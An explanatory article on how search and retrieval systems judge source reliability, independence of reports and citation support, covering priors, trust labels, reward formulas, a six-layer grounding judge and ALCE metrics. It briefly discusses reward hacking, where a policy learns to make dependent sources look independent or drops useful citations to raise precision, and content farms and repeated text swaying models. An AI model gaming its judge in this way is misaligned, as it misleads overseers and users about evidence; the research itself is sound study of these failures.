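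Most of the models could easily distinguish domains that differed widely in authority. Qwen3-32B picked the more authoritative of two domains 99% of the time when they were more than five levels apart. When they were less than two levels apart, it was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. Adding text from the two pages raised this to 73%. But when the models rated a whole list of domains at once, adding text made them worse, and Qwen3-32B's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63. Yao and colleagues suggest that long passages draw the model's attention to writing style rather than authority.

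In pilot experiments for *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests search agents on small artificial internets, models also struggled to tell sites of medium credibility from better and worse ones, so the main experiments left medium sites out. A judge model may therefore be reliable for government agencies and conspiracy sites, but much less so for the trade magazines, company blogs and local newspapers in between.

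### A score attached to each document

A developer can also decide how reliable each type of source is before anyone asks a question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply a document's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its type:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $d$ the document and $s$ the type of source. They set $\lambda$ by hand for health information: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Such a score is called a prior because it represents a belief about the document before anyone has read it.

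Suppose a blog post has a similarity of 0.80 to a question about vaccines and a journal article has 0.60 (invented figures). The blog post ranks first on similarity alone. Multiplying each similarity by the prior for its source type puts the article first, with a score of 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 against 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 for the blog post. Even with a perfect similarity of 1, the blog post would score only 0.50. With these priors, a journal article scores higher than a blog post whenever its similarity is more than about 53% of the blog post's.

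Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula on 120 health documents and ten questions. For each question, the system took the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. Precision at 5, the share of those five that are relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from an average of 2.4 relevant documents per question to 3.6.

This result is strange because $\lambda$ contains no information about a document's topic, and the relevance labels were supposed to depend only on topic. The relevant documents in this small collection may have come more often from highly rated types of source. The formula was much less effective against ten false documents that the researchers had planted. Reranking reduced their share of the top five from 32% to 28%, and on two of the ten questions their share went up.

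Even that small improvement depended on accurate labels. The system knew each document's source type from its metadata, and the planted documents were correctly labelled "AI-generated" or "user-generated". When the researchers gave false documents more respectable labels, the formula was less effective at suppressing them. On the open web, someone has to work out the source type first, and whoever writes a misleading page has a reason to disguise it.

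Reliability scores can also combine several kinds of evidence about a site. *CRED-1* (2026), a public dataset of domain scores, gives half the weight to how existing lists classify a site, for example as "fake", "mixed" or "reliable". It gives 15% each to another credibility rating and to how often fact-checkers have examined the site's claims, and 5% each to popularity and age. A site in the "conspiracy" category gets 0.05 points for its category and another 0.05 for its age if it is at least twenty years old.

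### What happens when the model sees the label

The developer can put the reliability label in the model's input instead of using it to rank documents. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, studied models that read a claim and some evidence, with a trust label on each source. The labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check (a website that rates news outlets), a hand-made list of about 150 domains, and rules based on web address endings. Each model returned a verdict, a confidence level and a decision on whether to search further.

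Su and colleagues then swapped the "high" and "low" labels and left the evidence unchanged. They argue that the labels should affect the model's confidence and its decision to search, but that the verdict should follow the evidence. Confidence and search responded as intended, but some verdicts also changed. In the main test, the swap changed 10.5% of confident verdicts from a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters before GRPO training and 15.0% after.

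The reward gave points for the right format, the right verdict and citing evidence, but had no term for trust. The evidence refuted every training claim that had a low-trust source, so the policy may have learned to treat the low-trust label as a hint that the claim was refuted. A judgement of source quality can thus influence training through the data even when it isn't part of the reward.

Some changed verdicts are reasonable. The increase in changes came entirely from switches to or from "not enough information", while reversals between true and false fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. A cautious fact-checker might well withhold a verdict if all its sources turned out to be poor, and Su and colleagues accept that some systems should do this. Reversals are harder to defend. In one case, raising the label on a single Facebook page turned a confident "supported" into an equally confident "refuted".

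Adding reward terms for responding sensibly to trust labels did not reduce the changes. Training on each claim twice, once with swapped labels and the same correct verdict, reduced the changes from 8.9% to 7.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model but had no detectable effect in the larger model.

### Learning reliability from past answers

Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, estimate a source's reliability from its record. Every source starts with a score of 10. After each question, the system estimates how much each retrieved document $d$ contributed to the answer, written $f(d)$. One way to do this is to generate answers from different subsets of the document's sentences and measure how much each sentence changes the result. The system then updates the score $R_i$ of the document's source:

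$$R_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} R_i + f(d) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ R_i - f(d) & \text{if it is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

The score stays the same if the retrieved documents don't support the answer. So when the model ignores a source and answers correctly from memory, the source gains credit only if it happens to agree with the answer.

For later questions, the system ranks documents by a weighted sum of relevance and reliability, with $\sigma$ rescaling the reliability scores to run from 0 to 1:

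$$\text{score} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{relevance} + \alpha\,\sigma(R_i)$$

Lu, Tang and colleagues tested this on six simulated sources that held the same Wikipedia documents, but with different shares of the answers replaced by random words, from none in the cleanest source to all in the worst. After 500 warm-up questions, a small Llama model with reliability scores answered 43% of questions correctly, compared with 31% for a system without the scores and 44% for one with undamaged documents.

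The method worked less well when each source held different documents. Accuracy rose only from 29% to 31%, because the most reliable source often had nothing on the question and the formula still ranked its irrelevant documents highly. Setting $\alpha$ to 1, so that relevance no longer counted in the final ranking, lowered accuracy even when all sources covered the same material. The update rule also needs someone to say whether each answer was correct, which is easy with a benchmark but hard for users, who usually don't know the answers to their own questions.

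### Points for well-rated sources

The clearest published reward with a term for source quality comes from medicine. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R³*, trained models to search a collection of research papers, Wikipedia entries, textbooks and clinical guidelines. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, gives each retrieved document a level $e$ from 1 to 6 on the hierarchy of evidence used in medicine, where 1 is the most credible. Such hierarchies usually place systematic reviews and randomised trials above case reports and expert opinion. For $D$ retrieved documents, the quality score is:

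$$R_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\bigl(6-(e_j-1)\bigr)$$

A document at level 1 earns 6 points, one at level 3 earns 4 and one at level 6 earns 1, for an average of about 3.7. Training rescales this average and adds it to the points for correct format, a correct answer and the share of the reasoning that draws on retrieved material. The quality term applies only in the second of three training stages. When Lu, Liang and colleagues removed it, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on medical benchmarks fell from 56.0 to 54.2.

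A level in this hierarchy is more informative than a score for a whole website because it describes the kind of evidence in one document, so a weak case report does not score higher for appearing on a famous journal's site. However, the term scores the documents that the model retrieves, whether or not it cites them, so a model could earn full points for finding a systematic review and then base its answer on something else. Because the score is an average, a model that has found one excellent review also loses points if it then retrieves a useful but lower-level study.

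WebFilter's reward encourages the model to search selectively but doesn't rate the sources. An answer that would otherwise earn nothing gets 0.1 if the model used an operator such as "site:" in at least one search query. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the model looks for the Eiffel Tower on gov.cn, finds nothing, answers that the tower is in Rome and still earns 0.1. In another attempt, it searches Wikipedia, answers Paris and earns 1.

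The small bonus is meant to make the model try operators early in training, and their use rose from 10% to 75%. Answer accuracy, as judged by a model, was 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points higher than with DeepResearcher, the strongest rival web-search agent. The bonus is the same whatever site the model names, so any preference for good sites must come from the prompt or the reward for correct answers.

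Many rewards for research agents have no separate term for source quality. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), 70% of the reward comes from a rubric that describes a good report and 15% from citations, with 5% each for format, number of searches and length. The citation part measures whether references point to material that the agent retrieved and whether that material supports the claims. Unless the rubric mentions sources, an agent gets the same reward for citing a content farm as for citing a national statistics office that supports the same claim. *SOAR* (2026) describes "source-aware" training, but it rewards an agent when the evidence source it declares matches the evidence it used, however reliable that source is.

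No frontier laboratory has published a reward formula with a term for source quality. OpenAI says in *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) that it used reinforcement learning to train a model to "read trusted sites" and "cite reliable sources", but it doesn't explain how training identified such sites. For its deep research agent, OpenAI describes a grader model that compares responses with known answers or rubrics. Some of the rubrics may well cover sources.

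Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a judge model that scores source quality, including whether an agent preferred primary sources to weaker secondary ones. Anthropic presents the judge as an evaluation tool and does not say that its scores serve as a training reward. AI laboratories may use such rewards privately, but outsiders cannot examine them.

### Adding quality to support, or multiplying them

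A reward that covers both source quality and support has to combine the two scores, and how it combines them can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose answer A cites a prestigious journal that barely supports its claim, while answer B cites a little-known site that supports its claim well.

| | Support | Quality | Equal-weight sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
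| Answer B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

With equal weights, adding the quality and support scores ranks A first, because the journal's prestige makes up for a passage that doesn't establish the claim. Multiplying the scores ranks B first, because low support reduces the value of high quality. The narrow margins would not weaken the effect on training, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward.

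*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) uses a multiplied reward, though not for source quality. Each sentence's credit is the product of three tests: whether the policy wrote the sentence instead of copying it, whether the sentence says something that needs evidence, and how well the retrieved passages support it. A zero on any test removes all credit, so a copied sentence earns nothing however well the passages support it.

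Multiplication is a safer default than an equal-weight sum, but it doesn't guarantee that the better-supported answer scores higher. If B's quality were 0.35 instead of 0.4, its product would drop to 0.28 and A would again score higher. Multiplication can also penalize obscure sources heavily. With the priors for health documents above, a claim that an unknown site fully supports would score 1.0 × 0.35 = 0.35, less than the 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for a claim with only 0.4 support from a journal article.

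Changing the weights in the sum would also help, since B scores higher than A once support carries more than about 55% of the weight. A more dependable rule would count quality only when support reaches a minimum level, say 0.6. Quality could then decide between two well-supported answers, but it could not make up for A's weak support.

### Whether a high rank means a reliable page

A system that treats the top search results as good sources can favour unreliable ones, because rank does not always reflect reliability. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions of its research agents consistently chose content farms optimised for search engines over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic says that adding advice about source quality to the prompts helped. Scores based on source type would also undervalue some of these authoritative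 sources, because they would place an expert's blog well below an ordinary news story.

Yao and colleagues tested the assumption more directly with 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs. Each question came with ten web pages, chosen to mix high and low PageRank. Keeping only the page that a model rated most relevant lowered accuracy for four of the five models, compared with using all ten. Keeping only the page whose web address looked most authoritative raised accuracy for all five, by 6 to 18 percentage points. The researchers chose subjects where weak sources often give plausible wrong answers, so the gain would probably be smaller on everyday questions.

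This suggests that reputation is a useful signal of reliability and that relevance alone is not. But PageRank isn't a good measure for every page. Yao and colleagues point out that it can be slow to recognise new authorities. It can also rank a news aggregator above a respected specialist blog, and give low scores to official websites that few other sites link to.

In an earlier paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pages that disagreed about contentious questions. Here too, the models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question, and they largely ignored features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

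Later studies test the influence of the source separately from the text. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) does this with equally plausible but conflicting facts. It distinguishes presumed credibility, such as a general belief that government sources are reliable, from reputed credibility, which comes from third-party reports. The labels that Su and colleagues swapped convey reputed credibility, and they strongly affected confidence and had some effect on verdicts. Models may respond to a label that calls a source reliable even if they pay little attention to signs of quality in the text.

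This gives publishers a reason to write pages for AI systems to cite, a practice that marketers call generative engine optimization. If models favour pages that closely match the question, a publisher can write a page around the exact question users ask without making it any more accurate. The content farms in Anthropic's example show that pages written to rank well in search engines can reach an AI system's answers. Those pages may not have been written for AI systems, so they are only indirect evidence about generative engine optimization.

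*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) rated the domains that chat assistants cited, mainly using Media Bias/Fact Check, and found that Perplexity, an AI search service, had the highest source credibility. But the comparison excludes domains without a rating, and Media Bias/Fact Check covers only about 8,000. A new content farm with no rating would therefore not count against an assistant, however often the assistant cited it.

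### Who should decide which sources are good

The case for expert ratings is that they are consistent and open to inspection. A publisher can see its score and dispute it, which it can't do if the preference exists only in a reward model's weights. Some fields also have standards that most specialists accept, such as medicine's hierarchy of evidence.

Lu, Tang and colleagues object that whoever controls a central list can change its scores to favour particular sources, and that everyone who relies on it inherits its errors. Their system keeps the scores on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers, for about one to three cents per update. The ledger makes tampering easier to detect, but the scores still depend on users' feedback about which answers were correct. In Search Arena, users' votes slightly favoured answers that cited TikTok and slightly disfavoured those that cited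 Wikipedia, which suggests that users can be poor judges of sources.

Another option is to leave the decision to readers. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that the best practice among human experts is to present evidence of a source's reliability and explain disagreements to the reader. This respects the reader's judgement and works even when experts disagree. But it takes time that many readers won't spend, and a link alone was evidently not enough help for the participants who put more trust in answers with random citations.

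Readers cannot judge source quality during training, because the reward must include a score for it before any reader sees the answer. Someone has to choose that score, and the strongest objection to current practice is that outsiders often cannot see who chose it or why. For example, OpenAI's announcement of its shopping model explains how merchants can make their sites available to the model, but does not name the sites that OpenAI treated as trusted in training.

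## Judging several sources together

Rating documents individually cannot show whether they are independent evidence. Suppose three newspapers print the same Reuters story about a factory fire. An answer can cite all three, and each may be a reliable paper, but if Reuters got the number of deaths wrong, all three repeat the error.

Such copying is common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked 18.9% of a random sample of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many of the articles' near-copies were not in the sample. Of 150 linked pairs they examined, 52 shared a news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced the same press release. Most of the rest were false matches.

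### How much a repeated report is worth

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on AI agents with long-term memory, gives a strict definition of independence. Trace each document back to its roots, the sources that derive from nothing else. Two documents $u$ and $v$ are independent if each has at least one acceptable root and their sets of roots do not overlap:

$$R_u \neq \varnothing, \quad R_v \neq \varnothing, \quad R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing$$

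Under this rule, an article that adds its own interview to a press release does not count as independent of one that only reprints the release, even though the interview is new evidence.

Statisticians treat dependence as a matter of degree. If the errors of $k$ reports are normally distributed and any two have correlation $\rho$, the reports are worth this many independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

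Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, when each is a yes-or-no report that is right 65% of the time. The three are worth 3 independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if the reports are copies.

When the prompt stated the correlation between the reports' errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly right, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies of a report the weight of 2.9 independent reports. Telling the two larger models to count each source once made them less accurate when the errors were unrelated, because they then ignored real evidence. Models that answer from web sources are not told this correlation.

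### Models that count copies

Metales and colleagues tested how identical reports affect judge models, using false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. For a small Llama model, the share rose from 6% to 71%. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note, but it then rejected every claim, including the true ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a stated origin can change how much weight a model gives to evidence even when that origin is unverified, so whoever writes the text can exploit this.

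Repetition can also override source quality. In *Whose Facts Win?*, 13 open models preferred a government source to a social media user, but switched to the user's version when the prompt contained it twice. The second copy shifted the models' preference by an average of 34 points when it came from a different user and 30 points when it came from the same user. Naming both users above a single copy shifted it by only 6 points, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text. Instructions to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Fine-tuning one model reduced the effect by up to 79%.

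One remedy is to remove copies before the judge reads the evidence. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real articles, and removing copies cut the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from 57% to 9%. However, the test made detection easy because the same detector had originally found those copies. Software that compares wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites similar work on RAG, in which differently worded passages got past filters for near-duplicates.

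Metales and colleagues therefore also checked how many of an article's names, figures and quotations were missing from an earlier one. This check flagged 91% of phi4's rewrites but only 17% of articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

### Four answers of "1945"

An outcome reward, which scores only whether the final answer is right, doesn't discourage a model from citing copies of the same report. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four answers that all say "1945" and earn the same outcome reward but rest on different evidence. A model could get a date like this from memory, from one page, from several such copies or from separate records, and only the separate records provide independent confirmation.

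The researchers, from Peking University, Tencent and Renmin University, propose a framework called Cross-Source Evidence Grounding. A judge model reads the question, all the retrieved documents and the answer, and works through up to six layers:

1. Does each central claim cite a retrieved document on the same subject?
2. Do at least two cited sources support the claim?
3. Do those sources have at least two separate origins?
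4. If the retrieved documents contradict each other about the claim, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. If the documents agree, does the answer combine them without exaggerating or understating what they say? If they conflict, does it say which source takes which position?
6. If they conflict, does the answer weigh them sensibly by authority, date and type of evidence?

The answer's label is the number of the first layer it fails, or 7 if it passes every layer that applies. Answers based on agreeing documents skip the sixth layer.

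Several of the judge's prompts use the approval of "Drug Y" as an example, and we can extend it to show the whole process. Suppose an answer says that the FDA, the US drug regulator, has approved Drug Y for early-stage use. The answer cites the FDA's approval letter and a newspaper article. The search also returned an older health blog saying that the drug has not been approved.

The answer passes the first layer because both citations exist and concern Drug Y. The judge leaves exaggeration for the fifth layer, because otherwise every exaggerated answer would stop at the first. The answer passes the second layer because it has two supporting sources. At the third, the judge traces each source's support to its origin, which Zhao and colleagues call its evidence root. If the newspaper only paraphrased the letter, there is one root, and the answer gets label 3 for what they call false corroboration.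 If the reporter confirmed the approval through separate interviews, there are two roots, and the answer continues to the next layer.

At the fourth layer, the judge compares all the retrieved documents, including those the answer doesn't cite. The blog contradicts the letter, so an answer that ignores the disagreement gets label 4. This comparison partly addresses the cherry-picking that worried WebGPT's developers, but it can't reveal evidence the search never returned.

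An answer that states "some sources say yes, others say no" passes the fourth layer but not the fifth, which requires naming the sources on each side. An answer passes the sixth if it gives more weight to the FDA letter because the letter is official and more recent than the blog. In a harder case, an answer can also pass by stating that the evidence is too weak to settle the matter and identifying what is missing.

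### What correct answers rested on

Zhao and colleagues audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All of them had passed the service's own check of the final answer, so an outcome reward would have counted them as successes. Yet 43.8% failed within the first three layers: 33.2% cited several pages with one evidence root, 9.0% lacked a valid citation, and 1.6% relied on a single source. A test that looked only for citations would have passed most of these failures.

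The assistant was even worse at handling conflicts. Of the 54 answers that reached the fourth layer with conflicting documents, 32 ignored the conflict and 16 mentioned it without properly attributing the positions. One failed at the sixth layer, and five passed every layer. These figures come from one mainly Chinese service and may not apply to others.

### Building cases and training a judge

Ordinary answers provide few training examples for the later layers. Zhao and colleagues collected answers from the open model Qwen3-8B and got 2,636 examples for the first layer and 72 for attributing conflicts. They therefore constructed cases from real search results. For each case, they identified the central claim, grouped the supporting documents by evidence root, and added documents if the case needed something else, such as a conflict. They then rewrote the answer to fail at a chosen layer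 or pass them all.

The added documents could have revealed the intended label. In an early version, a simple rule based on date format, clean text and short length found 90.5% of them with no false alarms. The rule found none after Zhao and colleagues matched the style of each document to the pages around it, placed it at random, and added the same number of documents to every case. They also noticed that about 81% of the early answers meant to fail the sixth layer used emphatic language, so they rewrote these answers in a neutral tone to keep the judge from learning to penalize tone.

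The benchmark includes 1,160 of the 1,856 test cases constructed. For each included case, independent frontier models had to reproduce the whole intended path, and human experts made the final decision. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering removes the hardest cases. Agreement between models can also be weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason that agreement between newspapers can. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of ten judge models had an average correlation of 0.206. By the formula above, the ten were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges.

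The best reward model is based on Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. It was first trained to imitate a larger model's judgements, using only those with the right verdict, and then trained with GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts. Its accuracy at giving the exact label rose from 38.3% to 83.9%. The only model to beat it without this training, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 86.6% but has 80 times as many parameters. With GRPO alone and equal numbers of examples, training on constructed cases raised accuracy by 12.6 points more than training on ordinary answers for the 4-billion-parameter model, and by 20.2 points more for one twice its size.

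Real news may be harder for this reward model than the benchmark. In the third layer, the model is prompted to look for matching text, identical figures and credits to the same source. Journalists' own rewrites may have few of these signs, which is why most of the detectors that Metales and colleagues tried failed on them.

### Rewarding the policy for better evidence

Zhao and colleagues used the reward model to train Qwen3-8B as the policy. They froze the search results for each question, so the policy could change only its final answer. An answer with label $y$ earned:

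$$r = \frac{y - 1}{6}$$

Label 1 earns a reward of 0, label 4 earns 0.5 and label 7 earns 1. For 512 questions, an independent frontier model judged answers generated before training and after 200 training steps. The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

| Label | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2: one source | 42 | 4 |
| 3: several sources, one origin | 123 | 172 |
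| 4: conflict ignored | 63 | 110 |
| 5: poor combination or attribution | 53 | 123 |
| 6: poor weighing of a conflict | 20 | 33 |
| 7: passed every layer that applied | 25 | 50 |

Much of this gain comes from answers that previously lacked a valid citation. Among answers with one, the mean label rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. The policy learned more than how to format citations, since the share of these answers with labels 5 to 7 rose from 30% to 42%. But after training, about a third of all answers still cited several sources with the same origin.

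The reward may be partly responsible. An answer that cites one source earns 1/6, and adding a reprint of that source raises the reward to 1/3, although the reprint adds no evidence. An answer that cites only the FDA's letter also earns 1/6, even though the letter would settle whether the FDA had approved the drug. An answer that accurately cites two agreeing blogs with separate origins can earn 1, because the judge weighs authority only when sources conflict. Adding a score for each document's reliability could correct this.

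### The honest ceiling

When the search results are frozen, the retrieved evidence limits how high a label an answer can honestly earn. Zhao and colleagues call this limit the honest ceiling. If every retrieved page traces back to one press release, the answer has only one evidence root however it is worded, so its label should never be higher than 3. When an answer scores above its ceiling, the judge has made a mistake, which the policy may have learned to exploit by making dependent sources look independent.

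The reward model lists the evidence roots it finds and the documents under each, which helps researchers look for such cases. However, Zhao and colleagues do not report how many answers exceeded the ceiling, so it is unclear whether any of the improvement came from answers that the judge overrated. The final test reduces this concern by using a separate judge that the policy had not trained against. But both judges followed the same six-layer procedure, so both could overrate an answer that exploits a flaw in the instructions.

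An answer also earns no credit in the third layer for telling the reader that all the sources share an origin. The label stays at 3 even when the search has found nothing better, which is when this would be the most useful thing to say.

Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether the answers became more accurate. Two independent sources can both be wrong, and an answer that correctly attributes conflicting claims can still reach the wrong conclusion. They say their reward should supplement a check of the final answer. They also tested only one small policy model, so it is unknown whether a stronger model, which might already cite well, would gain as much.

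### Conflicts that need different responses

Preferring the more authoritative or recent source works well when another source is out of date or false, but sources can also disagree for other reasons. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, sort retrieved documents into five patterns: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation. An answer should give a balanced summary of conflicting opinions but clearly correct misinformation.

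Mishra and colleagues trained four open models to judge each document, identify the pattern, and then answer or refuse. They measured the models' decisions to refuse with an F1 score, which falls with both missed and unnecessary refusals. Untrained models scored at most 0.43 out of 1, while trained models scored at least 0.83. The models learned by imitating examples rather than from a reward. But because the judgements use fixed labels, a program can score each stage separately, so a reward could cover the choice of pattern as well as the final answer.

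A benchmark with one correct answer per question can hide disagreements between good sources. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026) studied handbooks for transplant patients from different institutions. The handbooks disagree, so a RAG system's advice can depend on which one it retrieves, and better retrieval revealed far more disagreement than earlier estimates. An outcome reward based on one institution's handbook could penalize a policy for correctly reporting another's advice. Cross-Source Evidence Grounding could reward the policy for reporting both, but only if the search returned both handbooks. Training on frozen search results can't teach a policy to search for the second one.

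## Checking whether a cited passage supports the claim

Citing two independent sources doesn't improve an answer if neither supports its claim. A support checker classifies whether a passage supports a claim. Most answers make several claims and cite several passages, so a program first has to split the answer into pieces that the checker can process. If the program splits the answer incorrectly, the checker may reject citations that do support their claims.

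Suppose a search returns three passages about George Harrison. Passage 1 gives his date of birth, passage 2 gives the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music*, and passage 3 describes the film *Wonderwall* but not when the album came out. A model then writes three sentences:

1. George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 (cites passage 1).
2. His album *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968 (cites passages 2 and 3).
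3. He was 25 at the time (cites passage 1).

All three sentences are true. The second has an unnecessary citation to passage 3. The third is missing a citation to passage 2, which gives the release date a reader also needs to work out the age.

### Claims, context and cited text

The simplest way to split an answer is to treat each sentence as one claim, but a sentence can contain several facts. In an example from *MiniCheck* (2024), one sentence summarizes an interview by saying that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control and that experts disagree. The sentence makes four claims, because it gives the airlines' view and the experts' view on both problems. The expert in the interview blames airlines for labour problems but accepts that they can't control the weather, so the claim that experts disagree about the weather is wrong. Checking the claims separately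 shows where the error is, but it doesn't reliably improve the verdicts. Splitting raised GPT-4's average accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered that of the best MiniCheck model by 1.4, and required two to four times as many checks.

The next step is to restore missing context, so that "He was 25 at the time" becomes "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out". When GPT-4 rewrote claims this way for seven datasets, it changed between 11% and 57% of them, but none of the checkers became more accurate. The claim and the passage usually concern the same person, so a checker can often guess who "he" is. The rewriting probably matters more when a system has to search for evidence, because "He was 25 at the time" lacks the name needed to find the right passage.

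The program then has to obtain the cited text. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses a report's formatting, rather than a language model, to extract each claim and its link, and then fetches every linked page. A success code from the web server shows only that the link works. The site may have corrected the article since the model read it, or may return a login page. Either way, the checker will reject a citation that was good when the model wrote it, unless the system kept a copy of the original text.

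Scientific papers are also hard to check because programs often can't open or read the PDF. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier citation-finding agent that fell back on titles and abstracts when this happened and made poor choices. Reading only the beginning of a long document can also miss supporting text that comes later. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) warns that this shortcut makes the share of unsupported citations look several times larger than it is.

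### Three kinds of checker

The oldest kind of checker is an entailment model. Researchers train it on pairs of texts to predict whether the second follows from the first, a task called natural language inference. A widely used example, TRUE, has 11 billion parameters and outputs 1 if the passage entails the claim and 0 otherwise.

Many of the pairs used to train entailment models are much simpler than a web page and a sentence from a chatbot. MiniCheck therefore trains small models on harder examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish the fact only when combined. It then writes one document containing all these sentences and another that omits one. The two documents look alike, but only the first supports the claim, so the small model has to learn to check every fact.

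The best of these models has 770 million parameters. On ten datasets with human labels, it averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 61.0% for TRUE. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. Running all 13,000 checks cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. On answers to expert-written questions, no checker scored above 60%.

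Developers can also give a large model a rubric, a set of written instructions for judging support. The wording affects how strict the judge is. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes the instruction "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful". *GRACE* (2026) counts a claim as supported if it follows logically from several passages together, while *MedRAGChecker* (2026) requires at least one passage to support the claim explicitly. With passages 1 and 2 both cited, the sentence about Harrison's age would pass the *GRACE* test but probably fail the *MedRAGChecker* test.

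The labels can also depend on which model does the checking. In *MedRAGChecker*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 judged the same medical claims against the same evidence. They agreed on 96% of the labels for one set of questions but only 32% for another.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark with two measures that most later work uses to score whole answers. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. ALCE avoids the problem of changing pages by using fixed collections of text, such as a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 100-word passages.

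Let $C_i$ be the set of passages cited for sentence $s_i$, and let $\phi(P, s) = 1$ if the checker decides that the passages $P$, joined together, support $s$. ALCE uses TRUE as the checker. The recall of a sentence is:

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \varnothing \text{ and } \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without $c$:

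$$\phi(\{c\}, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise its precision is 0. The scores for the Harrison answer, assuming that the checker makes no mistakes, are:

| Sentence | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Date of birth | 1 | passage 1: 1 |
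| 2. Release date | 1 | passage 2: 1; passage 3: 0 |
| 3. Age | 0 | passage 1: 0 |

Recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%, and precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Adding a citation to passage 2 in the third sentence would raise recall to 100% and precision to 4 out of 5, or 80%, because both passages are needed to establish the age.

The model could also raise precision by making the answer worse. If it deleted the only citation from the third sentence, precision would rise from 50% to 67% and recall would stay at 67%. Training a model with a reward based on precision could therefore lead it to drop useful but incomplete citations.

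Neither measure tests whether the answer is true. ALCE scores correctness separately, and Gao and colleagues found that correctness and citation quality can differ widely. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT gave 40% of the expected short answers when it read retrieved passages and 38% when it answered from memory. But citation recall was 74% for the answers written from passages and only 27% for the answers from memory, which a program had matched to passages afterward. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a method that runs an entailment check while writing the answer. Removing the check lowered citation F1, which combines precision and recall, from 77.7% to 68.9% but hardly changed answer accuracy.

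### Partial and joint support

ALCE penalizes some citations that readers would find useful. Suppose a sentence gives Harrison's birth date and birthplace, and cites a biography that covers both and a register that confirms only the date. The register alone can't support the whole sentence, and the biography supports it without the register, so ALCE counts the register as irrelevant.

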